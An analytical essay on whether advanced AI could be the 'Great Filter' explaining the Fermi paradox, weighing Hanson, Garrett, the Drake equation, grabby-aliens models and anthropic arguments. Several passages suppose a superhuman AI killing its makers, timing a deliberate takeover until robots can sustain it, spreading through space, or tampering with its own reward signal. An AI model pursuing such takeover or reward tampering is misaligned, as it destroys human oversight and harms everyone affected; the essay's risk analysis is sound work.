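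These difficulties suggest that AI will speed up capability research more than safety research unless companies deliberately favour safety. Amodei's proposed waiting period could help, because it would stop a new model from improving its successors' abilities but let it work on safety. But the two kinds of work overlap. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful for research.

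Slowing the loop also makes AI's help with safety more useful. In the example at the start, capability research went four times as fast, which put dangerous AI 12 months away. No amount of help from AI could create a margin, because 12 months of the safety work couldn't be hurried. If a speed limit held capability research to twice its old pace, dangerous AI would be 24 months away, and AI would only have to make the other 24 months of safety work go more than twice as fast. Lifland would call even that too optimistic, since he doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, with or without AI's help. If the safety work would take people ten years instead of three, AI would have to make the part that can be hurried go more than nine times as fast.

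## Could other civilisations have failed at this point?

If advanced AI is very hard to survive, other civilisations may have reached the same point and failed. That could help explain why astronomers have found no sign of anyone else.

Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was, meaning other civilisations. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and ten billion years old. Ivliev (2026) calculates in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that a probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light would cross it in about ten million years. That is a thousandth of the Galaxy's age, so a civilisation that began to spread long ago could have reached every part of it by now. Yet astronomers have found no technosignatures, or signs of technology detectable from another star, in some 60 years of searching.

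### Hanson's Great Filter

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, used this silence to draw conclusions about humanity's future. He listed nine stages between dead matter and life that visibly spreads across space:

1. a suitable star system
2. molecules that copy themselves
3. simple single cells
4. complex single cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
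8. a civilisation like ours
9. rapid colonisation of other stars

None of the billion trillion stars whose past we can observe seems to have produced the last stage. At least one step must therefore be very improbable, or several fairly improbable. Hanson thought there might be eleven hard steps. If each had a 1 per cent chance of success, a star would have one chance in ten billion trillion of passing them all, so probably none of the billion trillion stars would.

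We can't tell from the silence where the improbable steps are. Humanity has already been lucky if they are all in the past, but almost every civilisation like ours fails if one lies ahead. Hanson thinks finding life on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth would be bad news, because it would mean the early steps are easy and more of the filter may lie ahead.

Earth's history is a poor guide to how hard the past steps were, because we can only observe a planet where every step succeeded in time. Hanson compares the steps to five locks that someone has one hour to open by trial and error. On average, the easiest lock would take 36 seconds and the two hardest would take 10 and 100 hours. But in the rare cases when all five open in time, the two hardest each take roughly a quarter of an hour. Similarly, a step that took a few hundred million years on Earth might normally take tens of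 billions.

Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lay in biological evolution, but people have suspected AI for almost as long as the idea of the filter has existed. On a mailing list, a reader suggested that the filter might lie ahead, with AI systems failing to contain ruthless ones. Hanson replied in *Re: The Great Filter* (1996) that a filter ahead would leave humanity only one chance in 10^20 of ever spreading through space.

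### AI before a second planet

Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, developed this suspicion into an argument in the journal Acta Astronautica. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Other technical civilisations arise in the Galaxy, and they develop AI early in their technical history.
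2. Rival groups use AI as a weapon. It makes decisions so fast that a conflict could escalate into nuclear war without anyone having intended it.
3. AI that becomes superhuman no longer needs its makers, who use up energy and space. It could kill them with an engineered virus, for example.
4. A civilisation on several planets could survive a disaster on one of them and learn from it.
5. AI may become superhuman within decades because it is mainly a computing problem. Settling another planet could take centuries because it also has to overcome limits of energy, materials and biology.
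6. Almost all civilisations therefore fail before they have a refuge, and they typically remain detectable for only 100 to 200 years.

Garrett describes ways a civilisation could fail, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. His conclusion holds only if almost every civilisation fails in one of these ways. For humanity, the routes from fast AI progress to disaster are plausible but far from certain, so the missing estimate is a large gap in his argument.

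### How many civilisations exist at once?

Garrett tests his estimate with the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961. It gives N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy at any one time:

> N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_t × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, and L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. The terms in between are the share of stars with planets (f_p), the number of suitable planets around each of those stars (n_e), and the shares of such planets that develop life (f_l), intelligence (f_i) and technology (f_t).

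In the Drake equation, the product of the terms before L is the number of new technical civilisations per year. If one appears every ten years and each lasts 200 years (L = 200), there are twenty at any time, the ones that appeared in the past 200 years.

Garrett uses a lower rate of 0.01 new civilisations a year, or one per century. He gets this by multiplying 0.1 for the three astronomical terms, which are fairly well established, by an optimistic 0.1 for the three biological ones. He notes that biologists often suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. At Garrett's rate, if civilisations last 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at once.

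| A new civilisation appears every | Lifetime of 200 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 years | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 years | 0.02 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 million years | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 1 |

Civilisations that last only 200 years would almost always miss each other. *Dust to Dust* (2026) gives the example of an alien who visits Earth at a random moment in its past. People have broadcast radio for about 100 of the planet's 4.5 billion years, so the alien would have about a 1 in 45 million chance of arriving during that time.

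Signals from a civilisation pass Earth for only as long as it broadcast, however far they travel. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, argue that signals from any civilisation that broadcast in the past 100,000 years should be reaching us now, but this is true only if it broadcast for long enough. Signals from a civilisation 5,000 light years away that lasted 200 years would arrive 5,000 years after they were sent and pass Earth for just 200 years. In the example with twenty civilisations, we could therefore still receive signals from only about twenty at any time, and some of those civilisations would no longer exist.

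### Where do the 200 years come from?

The 200 years are mostly an assumption. Garrett takes predictions about when humanity might build superhuman AI and settle another planet, and applies a similar timetable to other civilisations. He doesn't calculate the figure from the lack of detected alien signals or from any observed rate of failure. Counted from the powerful radio broadcasts that began around 1930, his range would put humanity's failure between about 2030 and 2130.

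Astronomers have found no other civilisations, but this gives the figure little support. They could have found none under any combination in the table that leaves only a few civilisations, including lifetimes of a million years if new civilisations are rare enough. Garrett also says that current telescopes cover too little of the sky at once to have much chance of finding a handful of civilisations. If so, astronomers may well have missed a hundred, which would allow a lifetime of 10,000 years at the rate he uses for new civilisations.

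Rahvar and Rouhani use the lack of signals from other civilisations to estimate how long a typical one lasts. They assume that the Galaxy has a million habitable Earth-like planets and that each produces one technical civilisation during the five billion years when it can support life. A new civilisation then appears every 5,000 years on average. If ours is the only one in the Galaxy now, a typical lifetime can't be much longer than 5,000 years.

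They stress that this is an upper limit under optimistic assumptions, not a prediction. The limit is also very uncertain, because they consider anything from 100,000 to 10 million habitable planets plausible. Assuming 100,000 planets would raise the limit to 50,000 years, while assuming 10 million would lower it to 500. If intelligent life rarely develops, the limit could be far higher still.

Garrett has since proposed an explanation that requires no disaster. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, suggests that civilisations become undetectable when they replace the technology we know how to look for. He assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold between the time when we could first detect it and the time when something unrecognisable takes its place. A millionfold improvement is about 20 doublings, so the civilisation is detectable for 20 times as long as each doubling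 takes:

| Technology doubles every | Time detectable |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 2,000 years |
| 25 years | 500 years |
| 5 years | 100 years |
| 1 year | 20 years |

If AI drives progress to the faster rates, the detectable period is as short as the lifetime in Garrett's earlier paper. He puts 100 to 200 years into the same equation and again gets one or two detectable civilisations, but this time he concludes that civilisations "may be abundant and long-lived". The same result is therefore consistent with civilisations either dying early or surviving for a long time.

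The newer explanation has gaps too. In *SETI's blind spot*, Garrett (2026) supports his idea by pointing out that humanity has already replaced many of its powerful broadcasts with weaker digital signals. But he also lists things that could stay visible for much longer, such as automatic beacons and the waste heat from enormous structures in space. Some civilisations would presumably also develop slowly, making them the easiest to find.

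### Would a second planet protect anyone?

A self-sustaining settlement on another planet would help protect a civilisation from some of the disasters Garrett describes. It could survive a nuclear war that AI started by mistake on the home planet. It could probably also survive an engineered disease if it stopped incoming ships in time.

Settling another planet would offer much less protection against a hostile superhuman AI. Messages between Earth and Mars take minutes, and a settlement that depended on computers for its air and water would be a tempting target for a cyberattack. An AI that had taken over one planet could also use that planet's industry. Garrett himself says that machines would be especially well suited to space travel. Ivliev explains that they need no life support, can lie dormant for very long periods, and can tolerate many failed attempts. A few thousand settlers would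 therefore struggle to escape beyond the AI's reach.

Garrett also hopes that distant settlements could test advanced AI in isolation. Such a test might reveal a fault before it affected everyone, but only if the settlement kept the AI off its communication links and the other planets waited for the results. Otherwise, the settlement would add another group of developers who could make the fatal mistake.

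Garrett's timetable is also uncertain because he expects AI to be a key tool for settling other planets, so a fast takeoff could speed up settlement too. That would help only if people stayed in control of the AI long enough to use it, and by then the civilisation would already have survived the period he considers most dangerous.

### Collapse or an end to growth

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, propose a cause of failure that doesn't require a hostile AI. They begin with research on cities, which found that quantities such as total wages, patents, crime and energy use grow faster than population. With a typical scaling exponent of 1.2, these quantities are about 2.3 times as large in a city with twice the population.

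This kind of growth would reach infinite population and energy demand in a finite time, like a self-improvement loop with an elasticity of 1.2. A city has to avoid the resulting crisis with a major innovation, which then starts another period of growth. The next crisis comes sooner when the population is larger. At an exponent of 1.2, a tenfold rise in population shortens the time before it by about 37 per cent.

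Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet may be turning the world into a single city of this kind. Eventually, crises would arrive faster than people could solve them, and civilisation would collapse. They call this asymptotic burnout. AI could make it happen sooner because AI systems can exchange information without the limits of human attention.

The alternative, which they call homeostatic awakening, is for a civilisation to recognise the danger in time and give up constant growth for stability and well-being. They see small precedents in the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer and in the reduction of the world's nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000. Either outcome would explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, since neither a collapsed civilisation nor a stable one would spread across the Galaxy.

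This theory has an advantage over Garrett's because it allows some civilisations to survive for a very long time. But it depends on applying a pattern found in cities to whole planets. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that the pattern varies even between countries. In India, for example, crime grows more slowly than city population. They also argue that past collapses were local and that other societies took over what remained. The Eastern Roman Empire, for instance, grew stronger when the Western one fell.

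Jackson and Criado-Perez add that societies can learn from each other's crises. That would help less if the whole planet became one city, with no neighbours to learn from. A more serious problem is that AI could also speed up innovation, which prevents collapse in this theory. Wong and Bartlett give no reason to think that AI would hasten crises more than it would help people solve them.

A collapse also has to be permanent to explain the silence. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures for humanity over 1,000 years, with repeated collapses in some of them. Civilisation was active for between 38 and 100 per cent of the time. The model assumes that people recover after each collapse, so it isn't evidence that they would. But it allows for recovery, which Drake's single lifetime leaves out. If survivors can rebuild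 within a few centuries, a planet that stays habitable for another billion years could give them many chances to do so.

### Almost no exceptions

Any theory that blames the silence on a late failure has to explain why it catches nearly every civilisation, however different they are. Hanson said that such failures would have to follow "with a very high reliability". The table shows the chance that no civilisation at all escapes, if each one's fate is independent of the others:

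| Share of civilisations that fail | 10 civilisations | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a hundred civilisations had arisen, a danger that destroyed 90 per cent of them would still leave about ten, so it would hardly explain the silence. At Garrett's rate of one new civilisation per century, 50 million would have arisen in five billion years. For even odds that none escaped the danger, each could have had only about a one in 70 million chance of escaping it.

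These calculations assume that any civilisation that escaped would spread and that we would notice. Some might stay at home, but a single one that didn't could spread very widely. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models self-spreading machines that travel between galaxies at a tenth of the speed of light. If even one star in 10^16, or about one per 100,000 galaxies, had launched such machines, they would have filled more than 99.9 per cent of the universe by now. The model is deliberately simple and assumes that nothing stops the machines. Kipping also cites other astronomers who use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations that need every civilisation to behave alike.

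AI is a better candidate than most for a danger that every civilisation faces. A species that can send signals between stars probably has electronics and would sooner or later build computers. If that led to superhuman AI, the species would have to control it, whether or not it had rivals.

Civilisations that met the same danger would not necessarily fail in the same way. A species on a small planet could launch rockets more easily and might settle other worlds long before it built advanced AI. Another might be so cautious or long-lived that it spent thousands of years on each step. An AI that destroyed its civilisation could also spread to other worlds, which would make it another exception to the pattern of civilisations failing before anything from them spread into space.

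Other proposed late failures have the same difficulty. *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) suggests that species die out because they invent contraception and have too few children. This could happen everywhere only if no group on any planet kept having large families, because the descendants of such a group would eventually make up most of the population.

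AI could still be part of the filter without being all of it. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) proposes that advanced life is rare because the universe contains many ordinary dangers. If civilisations faced ten separate threats and had a 50 per cent chance of surviving each, only about one in a thousand would survive them all. AI might be one of those threats. Hanson similarly argued that even if only one world in a million survived war and ecological collapse, most of the filter would still need another explanation.

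We may not need a filter ahead of us to explain why the sky looks empty. Ivliev cites work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who found that uncertainty about biology is large enough to make it plausible that we are alone. Suppose there is an even chance that the Galaxy contains 20 other civilisations and an even chance that it contains none. The average is ten, which makes an empty sky seem very surprising, even though its probability is one half. If we are alone because life or intelligence almost never arises, no other civilisation ever got as far as building AI.

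## Would a civilisation destroyed by its own AI leave a silent sky?

An AI that outlived its makers could spread through space in their place, so its victory wouldn't explain the silence. Katja Grace, who wrote her thesis on the Great Filter, raised this objection in 2010. Hanson made the same point in passing, writing that the disaster ahead "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis expanded Hanson's remark into an essay, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI is short for unfriendly AI). The argument has three steps:

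1. An AI able to defeat a whole civilisation could also build spacecraft that copy themselves.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy, and nearly all of both lies beyond the home planet.
3. The AI would therefore spread. We would either see it or not exist, because it would have used our planet too.

Garrett describes superhuman AI killing its makers but doesn't say what the AI does next. If each of a hundred civilisations in the Galaxy had only a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed by an AI that then spread, the chance that this happened to none of them would be about one in 38,000.

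The objection is no reason to think AI is safe. Lewis points out that intelligent life might almost never arise, and that a civilisation that does arise might have only a one in ten chance of surviving its AI. The sky would then be silent even though the danger to us was extreme. Silence is evidence only against the combined claim that civilisations like ours are common and that each is quite likely to lose to an AI that spreads. Lewis thought the silence should lower people's estimates of the risk from AI, but it should do so only to the extent that they believe civilisations like ours are common.

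### Could the AI fail too?

AI runs on chips and electricity that people produce. If a war or an engineered disease killed those people before robots could take over their work, the AI would stop when the power failed, and nothing would be left to spread. This fits the part of Garrett's argument in which automated weapons start a nuclear war that nobody intended.

For the sky to stay silent, AI would have to destroy its makers after it became powerful enough to end a civilisation but before machines could run one. A fast takeoff could create such a period, since programs improve faster than anyone can build factories. A deliberate takeover fits this timing less well, because an AI able to plan one would have good reason to wait until robots could keep it running. Nearly every civilisation would also have to be destroyed in that period, and completely, since survivors could rebuild.

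An AI might also destroy its civilisation and then fail itself. Rival AIs could destroy each other, or one could tamper with its own reward signal and neglect everything else. To explain a silent sky, though, failures like these would have to happen in almost every case, and before the AI had launched a single self-copying probe, because the probe's copies could keep spreading whatever happened at home.

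### AIs that stay at home or hide

A commenter on Lewis's essay suggested that an AI might have goals that need nothing from outside its own solar system. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) similarly suggests that perhaps no civilisation can sustain exponential growth for long enough to settle the Galaxy.

But a civilisation can spread without growing exponentially. If its frontier moves outward at a steady speed, the volume inside grows with the cube of time, so the percentage growth keeps falling. After a million years, the volume grows by only 0.0003 per cent a year.

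In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) replies to theories that such AIs stay at home by pointing out that a single exception could fill the Galaxy. An AI that stayed at home at first could also change its plans after 50,000 years, a delay too short to matter.

A physical barrier could keep every civilisation near its own star. Another commenter proposed that the smallest industrial system able to maintain itself might be too large to fit in a starship. The filter would then be space travel rather than AI, because civilisations would stay home whether or not they survived their AI.

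Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, considers two explanations for the silence that do not require civilisations to die early. Species that advertise themselves might attract something that destroys them, leaving only the discreet ones. Or intelligent species might keep quiet because they fear this. An AI could keep quiet for the same reason.

Caution would explain a lack of radio signals, but not why nobody has used the resources of our solar system. An AI afraid of rivals would also have a reason to occupy nearby stars before they did. And if something does destroy conspicuous species everywhere, it must have spread across the Galaxy, so we would still need to explain why we haven't noticed it.

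### Too fast to see coming

The most interesting reply came from a commenter who suggested that AI might expand at nearly the speed of light. News of it would then arrive only shortly before the AI did. The warning time is

> warning = distance ÷ speed of expansion − distance ÷ speed of light

The table shows how much warning we would get of an expansion that starts 100,000 light years away, on the far side of the Galaxy. The last column shows how many expansions would already be here if they started at random within the region of space and time from which light could have reached us. It ignores the expansion of the universe.

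| Speed, as a share of light speed | Warning | Visible expansions that would already have arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900,000 years | 0.1% |
| 50% | 100,000 years | 12.5% |
| 90% | 11,000 years | 73% |
| 99% | 1,000 years | 97% |
| 99.9% | 100 years | 99.7% |

At the higher speeds, an expansion has already overrun almost everyone who could see it. The only people left to observe the sky are those it hasn't reached, and they see nothing. Such speeds may not be achievable. The commenters noted that particle accelerators already bring particles much closer to the speed of light than this, but nobody had a convincing way to stop a probe at its destination.

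Even if the speeds are possible, this reply doesn't make AI the filter. Another commenter objected that if such expansions were common, they would have filled the Galaxy long ago, and most civilisations that ever saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier than us. Fast expansion can explain the silence only if expansions are so rare that they still haven't reached much of the universe. AI could be destroying most of the civilisations that build it, but something else would have to make those civilisations rare.

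### A universe that is filling up

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a model. It divides civilisations into loud ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and quiet ones, which don't do all three. In the model, loud civilisations start at random places, expand at one common speed, and stop only when they meet each other. No civilisation like ours can arise in space they already hold.

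The model doesn't depend on who is expanding. A commenter on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* said that "paperclippers", AIs that pursue a pointless goal such as making paperclips, would probably count as loud.

The first of the three numbers Hanson and colleagues needed is how steeply the chance of advanced life rises with time. If life has to pass *n* steps that each normally take far longer than a planet lasts, the chance of passing them all within a time T is proportional to T^n. With six such steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance of producing advanced life.

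They estimated *n* from Earth's history. Like the hardest locks in Hanson's comparison, hard steps tend to take about equally long on a planet that passes them all in time. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. If that remainder is a typical gap, there were about four hard steps. The gap before life appeared was about 0.4 billion years, which suggests twelve or thirteen. They used 6 as a middle value and treated anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

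The second number is how often loud civilisations start. Hanson and colleagues estimated it by assuming that humanity's date is typical of the dates when such civilisations begin, whether or not we ever become one. The third number is how fast they expand. The model implies that loud civilisations hold a third to a half of the universe at a typical starting date. If they expanded slowly, we should see enormous altered regions, many of them wider in the sky than the full Moon. We see none, so Hanson and colleagues concluded that loud civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light. Alternatively, the altered regions may look only slightly different, and astronomers haven't noticed them.

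With these numbers, there is about one loud civilisation per million galaxies, and it would take our descendants roughly 200 million to 2 billion years to meet one.

The main evidence for the model is that humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them two thousand times longer. If advanced life requires several hard steps, nearly all of it should therefore appear in the distant future. In the model, we are here now because loud civilisations will soon fill the space in which later ones might have arisen.

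This argument depends on planets around small, long-lived stars being good places for life. These planets face strong stellar flares, and many always keep the same side towards their star. In the discussion of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, one participant noted that if these planets have less life, or life with a slower metabolism, humanity looks less early and the case for many aliens is weaker. Hanson and colleagues reply that life may have many possible paths, including on ocean-covered planets, where most of these problems matter little.

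### How many quiet civilisations could there be?

The model also limits the number of civilisations that could have died quietly. Suppose there are R quiet civilisations for every loud one. Loud ones are extremely rare, so R has to be huge before we should expect even one quiet civilisation nearby. With six hard steps, Hanson and colleagues found these minimum values:

| To expect one other civilisation | Quiet civilisations needed per loud one |
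|---|---|
| Active at a time and place we could see today, anywhere in the universe | Over 1,000 |
| That ever existed in our Galaxy | Over 10,000 |
| Active in our Galaxy now | Over 10 million |

The first and last rows assume that a quiet civilisation lasts a million years. If it lasts only 200 years, as Garrett suggests, the last figure rises 5,000-fold to about 50 billion. For his one or two detectable civilisations to exist in the Galaxy today, fewer than one civilisation in tens of billions could lead to anything that spreads, including a hostile AI.

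If a civilisation like ours has a 10 per cent chance of losing to an AI that expands, R can be no more than ten. Under this model, the expected number of other civilisations that have ever existed in our Galaxy is then about 0.001. If a hostile AI is more likely to spread, fewer civilisations can have existed for it to destroy.

These limits apply only if loud civilisations are possible. If nothing can travel to other stars and set up industry there, R has no upper limit and the Galaxy could have held any number of quiet civilisations.

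### An empty Galaxy may be no surprise

There may be no need for a special explanation of why we see no other civilisations. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the puzzle comes from multiplying best guesses as if they were certain.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a simplified example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces a civilisation, and each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If all nine take their average value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be less than one in 10^43. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low draws make the product tiny.

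Sandberg and colleagues then replaced the example with real estimates. First, they took published values for each term of the Drake equation and recombined them at random. In 30 per cent of the combinations, the expected number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy was below one, which they treat as our being alone. Second, they used their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty, which is largest for the origin of life. The average number of civilisations was then 27 million, but the median was 0.32. The chance that we are alone was 52 per cent for the Galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe.

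These figures do not account for the silence. A search of a thousand nearby stars that finds nothing raises the first figure only from 52 to 53 per cent. If the absence of any settlement in our part of the Galaxy is also reliable evidence, the first figure rises to 99.6 per cent.

The silence also lowers the median estimate for the origin of life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on the kind of evidence, but lowers the median estimate for a civilisation's lifetime by about half at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the improbable step probably lies in the past and that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon die out.

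"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" reaches its conclusion because of which terms it treats as most uncertain. It lets the rate at which life begins vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, but the chance that a civilisation becomes detectable over only two. A Bayesian calculation attributes the silence mostly to whichever term is most uncertain, so the result was bound to favour an explanation in the past, that life rarely begins. The paper acknowledges that this could change if the second term were radically uncertain too. The choice of ranges still seems reasonable. Nobody knows how life began, and a chemical accident can easily have a chance of one in 10^50. It is much harder to see how civilisations that make their own choices could fail so consistently that their chance of success was anywhere near that low.

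### What silence can't tell apart

Bayes' rule shows why the silence is good evidence for a filter but poor evidence of where it lies. We update a set of theories by multiplying the probability of each by how likely our observations would be if it were true, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent. The starting probabilities in this example are invented.

| Theory | Before | Chance of a silent sky | After |
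|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are common and spread | 30% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Civilisations are common, but their AI replaces them and spreads | 30% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Civilisations like ours almost never arise | 20% | 100% | 49% |
| Civilisations are common, but nearly all end without a trace | 20% | 100% | 49% |

A silent sky makes the first two theories very unlikely, because they predicted a crowded one. The other two both predicted silence, so observing it does not change how likely they are relative to each other. Someone who began with 36 per cent for the third theory and 4 per cent for the fourth would still think the third nine times as likely, however long astronomers went on finding nothing.

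We therefore need other reasons to favour a filter behind us or one ahead. One such reason is that a filter ahead of us would have to stop nearly every civilisation that reached it.

### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Evidence about the early steps could distinguish between the two remaining theories. Like Hanson, Bostrom thought that finding life that arose independently on Mars would be bad news. If life had begun twice around one star, it would probably have begun on millions of other planets across the Galaxy, so a rare origin of life could no longer explain the silence.

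For example, someone might put 40 per cent on the origin of life as the main filter, 30 per cent on a later step in our past, and 30 per cent on something still ahead. Finding microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth would rule out the first and raise the other two to 50 per cent each.

Finding more complex life would be worse news. Bostrom wrote that discovering a fossil of an independently evolved animal with a backbone "would be by far the worst news ever printed". If only 3 of the 30 points for later past steps belonged to steps after the first animals with backbones, such a fossil would leave 3 points behind us and 30 ahead, making the chance of a filter ahead 91 per cent.

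The life would have to have begun independently of life on Earth. If microbes had travelled between Earth and Mars on a meteorite, finding them in both places would show only that life had begun once.

Until someone finds such life, the best evidence about the early steps comes from Earth. Bostrom looks for steps that happened only once, long after the conditions for them were in place. This rules out sight, flight and photosynthesis, which each evolved several times. The step from simple cells to cells with a nucleus took about 1.8 billion years and, as far as anyone knows, happened once, so it is a plausible past filter. However, a single success on one planet can't show how improbable the step was.

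Bostrom included superintelligent AI with destructive goals in his list of possible future disasters. The expansion objection makes it one of the weaker explanations on that list for the silence, however dangerous it may be to us. Finding life on Mars would therefore raise the probability of a disaster that leaves no visible trace more than that of an AI takeover.

### Does our own existence point to a late filter?

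Grace argued in *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* that our existence is already evidence of a filter ahead. Her argument uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), which gives more weight to possible worlds that contain more observers who could be us. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether an experimenter creates two people (heads) or one (tails), and all you know is that you are one of the people created. Under SIA, heads is twice as likely as tails. Many philosophers reject this and consider the two equally likely.

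Grace then imagines three planets and three stages of development, with humanity at the middle stage. In every version, only one planet reaches the last stage, because we see nobody who has. The versions differ in where the other two planets stop:

- If they stop before the first stage, one planet reaches our stage.
- If they stop between the first stage and ours, one planet still reaches ours.
- If they stop after our stage, all three planets reach ours.

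If the three versions start out equally likely, SIA makes the odds 1:1:3, so the probability that the filter lies ahead of us is 60 per cent. With a million planets instead of three, the odds would be 1:1:1,000,000. The same reasoning would break the tie in the Bayesian example. It would also overturn the conclusion of Sandberg and colleagues, because SIA counts heavily against any theory in which civilisations like ours are extremely rare.

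*Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace, 2010) compares SIA with two rival principles that can give similar results. The first favours worlds likely to contain someone with exactly our experiences, and it usually agrees with SIA. The second, the self-sampling assumption, favours worlds in which a large share of some chosen group of observers is in our position, so its results depend on who is in the group. If the group includes people who have survived the dangers ahead of us, this principle favours worlds where few people survive them. Grace concluded that anyone confident that one of the three principles is right should raise their estimate of the chance of human extinction.

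One objection is that SIA proves too much. It favours a theory simply for containing more people, with no limit. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* summarises Grace's thesis, and one of its readers joked that SIA would show that every solar system had produced a long series of civilisations, and so was evidence for dinosaurs on the Moon.

A second objection, made in *SIA won't doom you*, is that Grace's example leaves out time, although we know roughly how old the Galaxy is. If many civilisations had reached our stage only recently, none would have had time to spread, and the sky would be silent even if most of them had a long future. However, they would all have had to appear within a few million years of one another in a galaxy billions of years old, which would itself need explaining.

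*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* raises a more serious problem by applying SIA to simulated people. In one possible world, the filter is late and a million civilisations of ten billion people each reach our stage, for a total of 10^16 people. In another, the filter is early, and the one civilisation that survives it runs computer simulations containing 10^20 people who believe they are at our stage. SIA favours the second world by ten thousand to one, which would imply that we are probably simulated and remove the argument for a filter ahead. Someone who doubts that simulated people could have experiences can reject this step, but the example shows how easily the result changes with the possible worlds considered.

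Even if Grace's argument succeeds, it doesn't make an AI takeover the likely filter. It raises the probability of disasters that would explain the silence, and an AI that spread wouldn't explain it. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* therefore calls AI "less of a concern relative to other existential risks". This compares AI with other dangers and doesn't lower the risk from AI itself. It also doesn't apply to every danger from AI, since a war that AI started could leave a planet as silent as any other war could.
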